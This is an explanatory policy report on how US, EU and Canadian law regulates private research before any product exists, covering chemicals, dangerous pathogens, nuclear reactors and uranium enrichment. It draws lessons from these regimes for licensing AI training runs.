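# Precedents for Regulating Private Research and Development Rather Than Finished Products

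## What does it mean to regulate research before there is a product?

Governments regulate most technologies as products. A carmaker that wants to sell a car in the United States must certify that it meets federal safety standards, but the same company can build a prototype without airbags and crash it on its own test track without anyone's permission. The certification duty is a product rule, a legal duty that applies when someone sells a thing, releases it or puts it into use. A research-stage rule is a legal duty that applies while research or development is under way. For example, a laboratory that wants to keep live anthrax bacteria must register with the US government before receiving any, even if it never intends to sell anything.

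Research-stage rules have developed piecemeal. In the United States, they were introduced for nuclear research in 1946, animal experiments in 1966, genetic engineering in 1976 and, in stages from 1996, dangerous pathogens. Ordinary law on workplace safety, pollution and negligence also applies inside laboratories, but these rules impose additional duties specifically on research or the things it needs. They have drawn new attention because some people now propose similar rules for companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models.

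### The usual choice is to exempt research

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the main US statute on industrial chemicals, is a good test of how far lawmakers normally go, because it applies earlier than most product law. Under section 5, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. EPA must then decide, before the first commercial batch is made, whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, and it can limit or forbid production.

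Yet the same section exempts a chemical from the notice requirement if a company makes it only in small quantities and solely for experiment, analysis or chemical research, expressly including research "for the development of a product". EPA sets no fixed limit in grams or litres. For ordinary chemicals, a small quantity is whatever the research reasonably needs.

*Exemption for research and development* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) sets light conditions. A technically qualified person must use the substance or directly supervise its use, and the manufacturer must warn the people working with it of any health risk it has reason to suspect. A firm that keeps the work inside laboratories and follows prudent practice for substances of unknown toxicity does not have to review the hazard data it holds. The exemption lapses if any of the substance is used for another commercial purpose,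 with narrow exceptions such as impurities.

No one has to apply for EPA's research and development exemption for new chemicals, so the agency seems to have no routine way of knowing who uses it or for what. According to EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, the person claiming the exemption carries the whole burden of proving eligibility and may not distribute the substance to consumers. Other EPA reporting rules in the Code of Federal Regulations contain the same exemption for small research quantities, and the European Union's AI Act has its own research exemption.

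Waiting to regulate until there is a product makes sense only when the quantities of material stay small, few people come near it, those people know what they are doing, and failed candidates are thrown away.

### Two reasons to act earlier

EPA ran into this problem when it applied the chemicals statute to genetically altered microorganisms. EPA's *Microbial Products of Biotechnology; Final Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1997) explained that living microorganisms may reproduce, establish themselves outdoors and spread past the test site. A small quantity of microorganisms may therefore grow, unlike a small quantity of a chemical. For this reason, the agency limited the research exemption to work inside contained structures. For most commercial field tests, researchers must apply at least 60 days ahead and wait for approval, even if it takes longer than 60 days.

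When the research itself is dangerous, a rule on finished products comes too late to prevent harm. The *Sixth Report* of the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills, from a 2008 parliamentary inquiry, describes two British accidents. In 1978 smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham and caused the country's last fatal case. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out among livestock near Pirbright in Surrey, where a public institute and a private company, Merial, shared a site. Investigators thought the virus had most probably leaked through defective effluent pipes, and that vehicles had then carried contaminated soil to farms. Both occupants had handled the strain, Merial in much larger quantities, and the investigators could not establish whose virus it was. A rule covering only publicly funded research would have applied to the institute but not to Merial.

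Research can also injure its own subjects. On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men in London received TGN1412, an experimental antibody for leukaemia and autoimmune disease. *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody engineering, reports that the drug set off a life-threatening immune reaction that left some of them with permanent injuries. *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's failure, reports that a contractor was running the trial for a private company, TeGenero, and that the reactions began within minutes of the first infusion. The case shows that serious harm can occur before any product exists, but it doesn't show that requiring prior permission prevents such harm, because British regulators and an ethics committee had approved the trial in advance.

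The other reason to regulate research before there is a product is that some results cannot be taken back once they exist, however safely the researchers worked. In 2001, Australian scientists looking for a contraceptive to control mice unexpectedly made a lethal mousepox virus and published the experiment. Harris, in *Dual-Use Threats*, a chapter on the governance of biological technology, notes that the paper showed how someone might construct a new and highly virulent pathogen. Regulators cannot order the withdrawal of a published method as they can a defective car.

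In a later, privately funded case, David Evans of the University of Alberta and his team assembled horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Critics quoted in NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety* (2018) said the work had in effect revealed a recipe for smallpox. Evans said his team needed the virus for research and had no other way to get it, but NPR reported that there had been another possible way. US rules on research that could be misused did not cover the project. NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary from a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists several reasons: the experiments took place in Canada, a US company paid for them, and horsepox was not on the relevant lists of agents.

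### The case against early rules

The main objection to early rules is that regulators write them when they know least about the technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980, and it is now named after him. At first nobody understands a technology's harms well enough to control it properly. Later the harms become clear, but by then, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, groups with an interest in the technology have formed and obstruct control.

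Supporters and opponents of early regulation both use this dilemma. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach concludes from it that "upstream" management is better than rules that arrive after a technology has become entrenched. He is quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post that criticizes this view. Opponents argue that a rule written before the risks are understood will probably miss some real dangers and restrict a great deal of harmless work. Critics cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) make this complaint about lists of dangerous pathogens, an approach that "assumes that we already know what to worry about".

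Regulating research also has drawbacks. Defenders of the existing US system have argued, in print or to the Research Service's analysts, that wider biosafety rules would raise expenses for laboratories and funders, weaken competition and innovation, and push research to more permissive countries. Some scientists think the present rules already overlap too much. Restrictions also cause a loss that is hard to measure, because when paperwork keeps a researcher away from a topic, there is no record of what the work would have found.

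The strength of the objection from ignorance depends on the hazard. It is weak against controls on smallpox virus or highly enriched uranium, because people understood those dangers long before today's laboratories began working with them. It is much stronger against a rule for a new technique whose risks are still conjecture, although regulators can loosen such a rule as evidence comes in. EPA reviewed field trials of two soil bacteria under a policy it had issued in 1986, and its 1997 regulation exempted tests of them on ten acres or less, subject to conditions. Eleven years is a long time for a researcher to wait, but waiting for better knowledge before regulating is also risky when the results of research could be irreversible.

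### What a rule can attach to

A regulator cannot supervise ideas directly, so it needs a chokepoint, something that researchers need and an authority can control. Research-stage rules target six kinds of chokepoint: materials, facilities, people, experiments, money and information. Most regimes combine several.

Material is the most tangible thing a rule can control. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with the facility's records. Pathogens are harder to track because, as Harris points out, a small seed stock can grow into a large one and most dangerous agents also occur in nature. Controlling the facility works when the research needs a conspicuous building, such as a reactor. It works less well when the equipment is cheap and common, or when the building also has an innocent purpose. The Soviet Union, for example, hid much of its illegal biological weapons programme, which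 employed some 65,000 people at its peak, in facilities that also did civilian research. Rules can also apply to people, by requiring background checks or named and trained staff.

Rules on experiments target the activity that causes concern, regardless of who does it or where. Their weakness is that somebody must predict the result, and the prediction can be wrong. The mousepox team, for example, had expected to produce a contraceptive. A 2024 White House policy on federally funded biology relied on such predictions. It covered work with listed agents that researchers could reasonably expect to produce one of nine outcomes, including greater transmissibility or virulence.

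A government that pays for research can easily regulate it by writing rules into the grant, but these funding conditions do not apply where there is no public funding. A 2023 estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which the Congressional Research Service cites, put roughly a quarter of US research on human pathogens in the private sector. Information is the hardest to control because it moves through conversations, emails and conference talks, and secrecy rules restrict speech as well as conduct.

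The table places the main regimes by these attachment points.

| Regime | What it attaches to | Does it bind firms that take no public money? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US select agent rules (listed pathogens and toxins) | Material, facility, person, some experiments | Yes | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention; Department of Agriculture |
| US nuclear licensing | Material, facility | Yes | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
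| US Restricted Data rules (nuclear secrets) | Information | Yes | Department of Energy; Justice Department for prosecutions |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA | Money, experiment | No | NIH, with local biosafety committees |
| EU contained-use rules (genetically modified microorganisms) | Experiment, facility | Yes | Authorities in each member state |
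| US human-subjects rules | Experiment, often money | In part: trials of drugs and medical devices fall under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules whoever pays | Department of Health and Human Services and FDA, with local review boards |
| US Animal Welfare Act | Facility, through its use of covered animals | Yes, if they use covered animals | Department of Agriculture |
| EPA rules on new microorganisms | Experiment, when it has a commercial purpose | Yes | EPA |

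The NIH and EPA rows are nearly opposite, since coverage depends on public funding under the NIH Guidelines and on commercial purpose under EPA's rules. EPA treats research as commercial if a company directly funds any part of it or if the researcher means to profit eventually, and it cites a 1979 appeals court decision, *Dow Chemical v. EPA*, for the view that all research a company itself conducts qualifies. An unrestricted company gift to a university does not make the research commercial. EPA fully exempts contained work at institutions that must follow the NIH Guidelines as a condition of federal funds. According to EPA's *Microbial Products of Biotechnology* (2012), other commercial laboratories must keep records that prove their eligibility but do not have to report. The division follows from the limits of each agency's legal power, and EPA conceded that "there are no differences in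 risk depending on funding source".

### What an AI training run is

An AI model of the kind behind current chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters, which start out more or less random. The developer's computers feed the model a piece of text, have it predict what comes next, measure the error, and calculate how to change each parameter slightly to reduce that error. They then make the changes and repeat the cycle over trillions of fragments of text. A training run is this entire computation, and for a leading model it can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers usually follow it with shorter runs that teach the model to follow instructions, solve problems or refuse certain requests. These runs also count as training if they substantially change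 the parameters.

Training an AI model produces a file of parameters. In internal use, the developer's own staff run the model, for instance to write software or help with further research, before or without any public release. Release means giving outsiders access. The company can keep the file on its own computers and sell access over the internet, which lets it switch the service off later. It can also publish the parameters for anyone to download, but then it cannot get the copies back.

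A duty that applies during the training run is a research-stage rule, and a duty triggered by public release is a product rule. Internal use is harder to classify because the company has put the model to use, and may already be getting valuable work from it, but has not sold or released it. A law that applies only from the point of sale would not cover internal use.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. For the most common type of language model a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

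training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of text fragments processed

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips would finish in about 17 days.

The amount of computation used to train a model is an attractive measure for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But it only indirectly reflects what the model can do. Better methods and data let later developers reach the same ability with less computation. The figure also leaves out the computation used to run the finished model, which can improve its answers considerably.

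## How does the United States control private work with dangerous pathogens?

The Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories to register before they receive live anthrax bacteria, and it binds private companies regardless of who funds their work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which handles threats to people, runs the program with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the part of the Department of Agriculture that handles threats to animals and plants. They keep a list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. The agencies can refuse or withdraw a registration, so registration works as a licence.

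### From shipments to possession

The earliest version of these controls applied only to laboratories that sent or received dangerous agents. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not have to report it. Congress ordered these controls in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, and the Department of Health and Human Services issued the rules that October. Laboratories had to register before a transfer and document it on a government form. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Penalties* (1996), an individual who broke the rules risked a fine of up to $250,000 or a year in jail, and an organisation risked a fine of up to $500,000 per event.

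In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, and five people died. Congress first responded with the USA PATRIOT Act, which barred certain "restricted persons", such as people convicted of serious crimes, from possessing select agents. In June 2002 it passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which covers possession and use of these agents as well as transfer. That year Congress also made it a crime for anyone to possess a select agent without registration, according to a 2019 U.S. Congress report.

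The rules apply to any "entity", which includes corporations, partnerships and sole proprietorships as well as universities and government agencies. Under the transition provisions in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, holders of listed agents had 90 days to notify the government unless they were exempt, and the 1996 rules stayed in force until new ones were ready.

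Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that the new rules would affect more than 1,500 institutions. The FBI could not finish all the background checks in time, so the agencies let researchers work under provisional certificates if they had submitted all their paperwork by 12 November 2003, according to The Scientist's *US amends select agent regs*.

The last big change came in 2010, when President Barack Obama ordered the agencies to identify the agents with the greatest potential for mass harm if deliberately misused and to set stricter security standards for them. These are now called Tier 1 agents, and they include the pathogens that cause anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola.

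### How a company gets and keeps its registration

Suppose a small biotechnology company wants to develop a plague vaccine. It first checks *Select Agents and Toxins* (Code of Federal Regulations), which contains CDC's share of the rules and lists the plague bacterium as a Tier 1 agent. The rules also cover genetically modified versions of listed agents, and any DNA or RNA that can produce a listed virus in infectious form. They don't cover dead organisms, agents in their natural environment or small amounts of some toxins, such as up to a gram of ricin per lead researcher. The company may be able to avoid registering by working with a weakened strain that the government has excluded, but the exclusion ends if anyone restores the strain's virulence.

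If the company needs the real bacterium, it applies to CDC. For an agent that threatens both people and livestock, such as anthrax, it could apply to either agency. The application describes the work, the rooms, the agents and the people who will have access to them. Inspectors then visit, and the agency issues a certificate once the company meets the requirements.

A certificate covers one site, specific agents and specific activities, and the company needs approval before it changes any of these. The agencies approved 960 amendments in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for that year. Of those, 551 modified the stated objectives of the work or the attached documents, and 126 added new objectives. Regulators therefore follow research as it develops, which is unusual among safety regimes.

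Getting the certificate can take years. The agencies approved seven new registrations in 2024, including one applied for in 2019. An applicant may still be building its laboratory, so the agencies aren't necessarily responsible for the delay.

The FBI carries out a security risk assessment, an electronic search of records for facts that legally disqualify someone. It checks the company, anyone who owns at least half of it, and any manager in charge of the agents or of the staff who handle them. Government laboratories and public universities are exempt from the checks on the institution and its owners. The FBI also checks everyone who could get hold of the agents. Disqualifying facts include a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use and unlawful presence in the country. The agencies can also turn away anyone whom law enforcement or intelligence services reasonably suspect of terrorism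 or of acting for a foreign power. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval, which lasts up to three years. The FBI's checks that year disqualified 18 people.

The company must appoint a responsible official, whom the FBI checks. This person must have the authority to act for the company, be physically present at the site, and arrange a yearly inspection of every registered space. If the official leaves, the company must tell the agencies immediately and can continue only if it appoints another approved person.

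It also has to write security, biosafety and incident response plans, and review and rehearse each of them every year. Because plague is a Tier 1 agent, the company must have at least three physical barriers between an intruder and the bacteria. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must delay the intruder until they do. The company has to assess whether employees are suitable before giving them access, and keep monitoring them afterwards, partly through reports from colleagues. Government inspectors can come without notice and copy any relevant records.

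The company can obtain the bacteria only at this stage. CDC or APHIS must authorise each transfer in advance, and the authorisation expires after 30 days. The recipient must report the package's arrival within two business days, or alert the agency if it is more than 48 hours late. The agencies approved 231 transfers in 2024.

Even a registered company can't do whatever it likes with the agent. *Select Agents and Toxins* names three restricted experiments that need separate approval:

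- giving a select agent resistance to a drug, if the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make disease harder to control;
- making DNA that contains the genes for select toxins lethal in minute doses, which at present means botulinum neurotoxin;
- combining the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 so as to transfer the features that make SARS virulent, or the reverse.

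A company also may not possess the products of an unapproved restricted experiment, even if it buys them from someone else. In 2024 the programme received two requests for approval of restricted experiments, both to make versions of botulinum neurotoxin, and approved them.

Registration lasts three years at most, and the company normally goes through a comprehensive inspection before renewal.

### What happens to a company that breaks the rules

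The agencies can suspend or revoke a company's registration. The company must then immediately stop using the agents, secure them and follow instructions for their disposal. A revocation stays in effect during an appeal. Losing access to the agents could be worse than a fine for a firm whose only project is a plague vaccine.

The Code of Federal Regulations also allows a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for anyone else, including a company. Under the U.S. Code, a person who transfers a select agent to someone they know, or have reason to believe, is unregistered can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum is also five years for knowingly possessing an agent without registration, and ten years for possession by a restricted person, according to a summary of the U.S. Code's *Possession by Restricted Persons*.

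In practice the agencies usually try to get a laboratory to fix the problem. A laboratory with systemic failings can agree to a corrective action plan, which the agencies then monitor. If it declines, it has 30 days to correct the failings before it risks having its registration suspended or revoked. One institution entered such a plan in 2024, and the programme referred another for possible fines over problems with its inventory and records.

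### How much do the programme's figures show?

At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered entities, of which about 39 (17%) were commercial companies and about 12 (5%) were private non-profit organisations. The private share is probably larger, because the programme counts private universities as academic. The programme reaches private laboratories without burdening most of biology.

The agencies carried out 196 inspections in 2024 and did not suspend or revoke any registrations. The annual report treats the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules, but the number would also be small if inspectors overlooked problems. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days and after 19 days on average, despite a 43-day lapse in government funding. Prompt reports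 help laboratories that are waiting to hear what they must fix, but these figures do not measure how safely the laboratories work.

Evidence that the programme has changed behaviour is weaker. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report in *Catching bugs* (2023), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that the programme had suspended or revoked the permission of about ten entities by 2016. They compare this with the roughly 300 entities registered that year and conclude that the programme has made risky behaviour less likely. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how often the programme acts, since the ten cases built up over more than a decade and the 300 are only the entities registered at one time. Still, the cases show that inspectors found violations serious enough to stop work, and some of those laboratories would presumably have carried on otherwise.

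Anderson-Samways and Acharya also report, citing a study by Smith and colleagues, that the programme had prevented about ten restricted experiments by late 2021. This is the most direct evidence that a research-stage rule stopped specific experiments. The figure does not show whether any of the ten would have caused harm, or what useful knowledge was lost. It also excludes experiments that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

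Laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024, a category that includes needlesticks and animal bites as well as escapes from containment. Registered laboratories reported 83 of them, and unregistered ones, such as hospital laboratories that find an agent in a patient's sample, reported the other 190. None of the releases caused illness. The two groups are hardly comparable, because hospital staff often don't know what they are handling until the test comes back, so the counts don't show whether registration makes laboratories safer.

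The programme also reports that since 2003 select agent work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among workers, no known illness among the public and no outbreaks in animals or plants. This is a good record, but it is hard to tell how much regulation contributed to it, because serious laboratory accidents are rare and there is no similar group of unregulated laboratories for comparison.

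The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the programme had incomplete information on failed inactivation, where a laboratory treats a pathogen to make it harmless but some of it survives. The programme knew of 10 such incidents between 2003 and 2015, and GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* identified 11 more. One reason for the gap was that laboratories were not asked to identify these incidents on the reporting forms. The rules now require laboratories to validate their inactivation methods and the responsible official to investigate failures.

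Food Safety News' *GAO says USDA needs to tighten up policies at certain labs* (2017) describes how a private laboratory mistakenly sent a toxic form of ricin to a Department of Homeland Security training centre several times from 2011. The department discovered the mistake in 2016. Public laboratories have had similar failures. A Defense Department laboratory mistakenly shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years, and in 2014 officials found forgotten smallpox vials in a government storage room.

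GAO also criticised the programme for concentrating too much on preventing theft and too little on biosafety, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. needs to improve oversight of labs handling dangerous pathogens*. Its testimony *High-Containment Laboratories* warned that some agencies oversee their own laboratories, which could create a conflict of interest. This second problem mainly affects public research, since private companies are not part of the agencies that inspect them.

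### Agents that nobody knew they had

The programme can only inspect the laboratories it knows about. APHIS counted at least 100 reports since 2003 from institutions that had "discovered" a select agent they were not registered to hold, according to its proposed rule *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024). Some institutions had no registration, while others had one that did not cover the agent they found. Often a researcher had left and nobody had taken over the samples. Some vials were labelled with obsolete names for the pathogens inside, and some were in laboratories that had stopped using them decades before the rules existed.

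The 2002 notification deadline should have revealed these collections, but owners could not report collections they did not know they had. The figure of 100 includes only those that someone later found and reported. Because unregistered possession is a violation, a scientist who finds an old vial has a reason to destroy it quietly instead of reporting it.

The January 2024 proposal would have required anyone who discovered such an agent to report it immediately. CDC published a companion proposal, and the two agencies also wanted new rules on waste decontamination, high-containment laboratories and restricted experiments.

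Most of this is still unfinished. In December 2024 the agencies finalized only the changes to the list, removing five agents and moving Nipah virus into Tier 1 from 16 January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) deferred the other proposals to "a separate regulatory action". The regulations in force in August 2026 contained no specific duty to report discoveries. In September CDC proposed the duty again, with a new reporting form, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by the training company Learn Laws. Comments closed on 9 November 2026.

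### Engineered organisms and the fixed list

The select agent list omits some dangerous organisms, and better inventories would not fix that. The list does cover some engineered organisms. A modified plague bacterium is still a select agent, and in 2021 the government added hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses. But a company could make an unlisted virus much more dangerous without needing to register, at least until the government listed the result. Seasonal influenza is not on the list, for example, and neither was the horsepox virus that David Evans's team made.

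Revising the list can be slow. The law requires a review every two years, yet the agencies first asked for comments on removing the five agents in March 2020 and did not finish until December 2024. They can move faster when they see an urgent threat, but they can't add a new danger until someone has recognised it.

Other US policies address experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, most recently a July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research. The earlier policies that Anderson-Samways and Acharya reviewed applied only to institutions that took federal money, which left a gap in oversight of private work on unlisted organisms.

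Canada has tried to close this gap by licensing according to risk. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009 sorts microbes into four groups by the danger they pose to individuals and the community. Anyone working with a microbe in groups 2 to 4 needs a licence, unless an exemption applies, even if the microbe is not on any list. Canada also keeps a list of agents of particular security concern, which face stricter controls.

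Anderson-Samways and Acharya regard Canada's approach as better than the American one, though probably "far from perfect". They report that to get a Canadian licence, a research institution must assess the risks of its work and plan how to control them, from project design to the publication of results. A company proposing to alter a harmless virus would therefore have to assess the risks of what it might create.

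This seems an improvement, but it has drawbacks. Group 2 includes common causes of illness such as *Salmonella*, so Canada has to license much fairly routine work that the US programme does not cover. The system also depends on predictions, which can be wrong, as they were in the mousepox experiment. Anderson-Samways and Acharya base their preference mainly on the design of the Canadian rules and on other experts' opinions. They do not show that Canadian laboratories have had fewer accidents.

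### A model for licensing AI development?

Anderson-Samways and Acharya studied the programme to learn whether governments could license the development of advanced AI. They argue that some AI risks may arise during training, before a company releases anything. They see the select agent rules as a good precedent because the government requires a licence at the research stage, but only for dangerous work. A laboratory studying harmless bacteria does not have to register, and an AI licensing scheme could similarly exempt most developers.

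The paper draws on published studies, enforcement figures and interviews with three former CDC officials who had all worked with the programme as inspectors. The officials thought registration was very effective and said that some laboratories never get through it. They know the system well, but former inspectors may be inclined to think that inspection works. The paper also acknowledges that some of its lessons for AI do not come from the programme. In those cases, it uses the programme to illustrate proposals that AI experts already had reasons to support.

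Anderson-Samways and Acharya are more cautious about whether an AI agency could copy the select agent programme's use of federal inspectors. These inspectors mostly have the necessary expertise, although one interviewee said they often fall behind the latest research. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think outside specialists could advise the inspectors, but they expect recruitment to be harder in AI, where governments have struggled to hire talented people.

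Anderson-Samways and Acharya's biggest reservation is about the list, because the programme fails to anticipate new threats. They call this a major failing and think it would matter at least as much in a field that changes as quickly as AI. Checklists do work well for hazards that people already understand, and they are clear enough for inspectors to apply consistently. Anderson-Samways and Acharya therefore recommend combining fixed requirements with risk assessments, roughly as Canada does.

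I would put more weight on this reservation than on the precedent itself.

A regulator can name the plague bacterium before a company starts work on it, but an AI model's dangerous abilities may only become apparent during or after training. Risk assessment would not fully solve this problem, because informed experts can disagree widely about the risks of something that does not exist yet. Anderson-Samways and Acharya accept this, and suggest that it may be necessary to slow or pause AI development, or to invest more in safety, until assessments become more reliable.

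## How does nuclear law license private research reactors and uranium enrichment?

US nuclear law begins with a general ban, whereas the select agent rules cover only a short list of organisms. Under section 101 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may make, own or use a reactor without a licence. Section 57 applies the same rule to special nuclear material, which means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. These rules apply whatever the purpose, so a start-up that wants to run a tiny reactor for a month to test a new coolant needs a licence, just as an electricity company does.

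The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had reserved nuclear material and the plants that make it for the government, so the licences in the 1954 Act let companies into a field they could not enter before. This may partly explain why industry accepted such intrusive rules. It also makes nuclear power an unusual precedent, since most technologies start out in private hands with little regulation.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, licenses private research reactors and uranium enrichment. The Department of Energy and the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, can authorise some reactors without an NRC licence.

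### What counts as a research reactor

The NRC licenses commercial reactors under section 103 of the Act and research reactors under section 104c. For research reactors, it must impose only the minimum regulation needed to protect public health and national security, so that varied research can go ahead. According to the NRC's *Cost Expenditure Criteria for Research and Development Utilization Facilities* (2026), a commercial licence brings extra requirements, including review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a mandatory hearing and a fixed term of at most 40 years. The committee is a panel of independent experts who check the NRC staff's safety findings. The hearing takes place even if nobody opposes the project.

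The Act also requires committee review and a hearing for larger research reactors, known as "testing facilities". The term used to cover any non-power reactor above 10 megawatts. Under a newer rule, described in World Nuclear News' *NRC amends non-power reactor licensing regulations*, the NRC considers whether a person at the site boundary could receive more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly three years of natural background exposure, in a hypothetical worst-case accident. The lighter treatment therefore mostly benefits small reactors, most of which belong to universities.

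The line between the research and commercial classes depends on money. Since 24 April 2026, a reactor that is useful for research needs a commercial licence if its owner devotes more than 75% of the yearly cost of owning and running it to selling energy and other services, or more than 50% to selling energy alone. Suppose three reactors each cost $10 million a year:

| Reactor | Cost of selling electricity | Cost of selling other services, such as irradiating silicon for chipmakers | Cost of research and teaching | Licence class |
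|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 million | $4 million | $3 million | Research: all sales take 70%, energy 30% |
| B | $5.5 million | $0.5 million | $4 million | Commercial: energy takes 55% |
| C | $1 million | $7 million | $2 million | Commercial: all sales take 80% |

Under the NRC's previous regulation, reactor A would have needed a commercial licence, because the limit was 50% for all sales together.

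Selling research does not count against the owner. If a fuel company pays to test its new fuel in reactor C, the cost of those tests is a research cost. A private company could therefore run a reactor purely for profit and keep the research class, as long as it mainly sells research.

Congress first wrote the 75% and 50% limits into law in 2019, applying them to the share of the reactor's cost that the owner recovered through sales. In 2024 it changed the test to the share of the cost that the owner devotes to sales. For example, an owner might spend $4 million of a $10 million budget on irradiation services and sell them for $8 million. This owner would fail the 2019 test because the sales recover 80% of the budget, but would pass the current one because only 40% of the budget is devoted to them.

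The NRC expects the April rule to save itself and the 32 holders of research-class licences about $44,000 in total, and to attract no new applicants. The test is also a poor guide to danger, because a reactor could move into the commercial class when its owner finds more customers, even if its fuel, power and location stay the same.

### Hermes, a private test reactor

Kairos Power, a Californian company, is building a 35-megawatt test reactor called Hermes at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Hermes will use molten salt as a coolant and will not generate electricity. Kairos will use it to learn how to build and run larger reactors of the same type. The company needs a construction permit, which the NRC grants based on a preliminary design, and later an operating licence.

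Kairos submitted its preliminary safety analysis in September 2021 and its environmental report a month later. The NRC's project page, *Hermes*, gives the timetable that followed. The staff accepted the application in November 2021, then reviewed safety and environmental effects in parallel and asked Kairos for more information as needed. The advisory committee finished its review in May 2023. The staff completed the environmental impact statement in August, the commissioners held a hearing in October, and the NRC issued the permit on 14 December 2023, about 26 months after Kairos first applied.

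Building has been slow as well. According to World Nuclear News' *Regulator extends Hermes 1 reactor construction deadline*, Kairos broke ground in July 2024 and started safety-related construction, which the NRC oversees, in May 2025. The permit gave it until 31 December 2026 to finish. A company that misses such a deadline forfeits all its rights under the permit, but the NRC can extend the date for good cause. The regulation expressly lists "developmental problems attributable to the experimental nature of the facility" as good cause. Kairos Power's *Request to Amend Hermes Test Reactor Construction Permit CPTR-6* attributes the delay to the novelty of the work and the removal of old structures from the site. The NRC moved the deadline to 30 April 2029.

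Kairos did much of its development outside the licensing system. It built a full-scale, electrically heated copy of Hermes and pumped molten salt through it for more than 2,000 hours, according to World Nuclear News' *Kairos completes first phase of testing in ETU 3 reactor mockup* (2026). The copy had no nuclear fuel, so it was not legally a reactor. A developer can test pumps, salts and building methods this way without a reactor licence.

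When the NRC accepted Kairos's construction application, it announced that the company would have to apply separately for an operating licence (NRC, 2021). The agency's project page listed no such application in August 2026, and Kairos expects to finish construction in 2028. Before granting the licence, the NRC must find that Kairos has built what the permit allowed and can run it without endangering the public. Kairos also needs permission to hold the enriched uranium fuel, and each person at the controls needs an individual licence.

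Kairos therefore risks a refusal after it has paid for the building, but the NRC can judge a real machine instead of a preliminary design. If the current schedule holds, Kairos will run its first experiment with a nuclear chain reaction about seven years after it applied for permission to build.

### From a laser test loop to an enrichment plant

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, and weapons typically use around 90%. Enrichment equipment could in principle make material for either purpose, so lawmakers have a strong reason to regulate enrichment experiments as well as factories.

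Since 1990 the NRC has licensed enrichment plants under its rules for nuclear materials. According to the NRC's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*, Congress that year required an environmental impact statement, a hearing before a licence is issued, liability insurance, and an NRC inspection before the plant starts operating.

Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) uses precisely tuned lasers to change the properties of molecules containing uranium-235 so that it can separate them. It first ran the process on uranium in a small installation, called a test loop, at a nuclear fuel factory in Wilmington, North Carolina. In 2008 the NRC amended the factory's existing licence for special nuclear material to allow the experiments. GLE therefore needed the regulator's approval years before it had anything to sell. In 2012 the NRC licensed a commercial laser plant at Wilmington, but GLE never built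 it.

GLE now plans to build at Paducah, Kentucky, where the Energy Department stores large quantities of depleted uranium left over from earlier enrichment. *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the company has completed a large-scale demonstration of the technology and finished submitting its application in June 2025. *KY Uranium Enrichment Plant Gains License Approval* (gHale, 2026) gives the application date as 4 August 2025. The NRC issued the licence on 30 November 2026 and says it took 16 months, which fits the August date better. The licence allows GLE to enrich uranium to as much as 8%, but the company has not yet made a final decision to invest.

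Centrifuge developers went through a similar sequence. In February 2004 the NRC licensed the Lead Cascade, a small group of centrifuges that USEC wanted to run only to test their reliability. USEC started them in August 2006.

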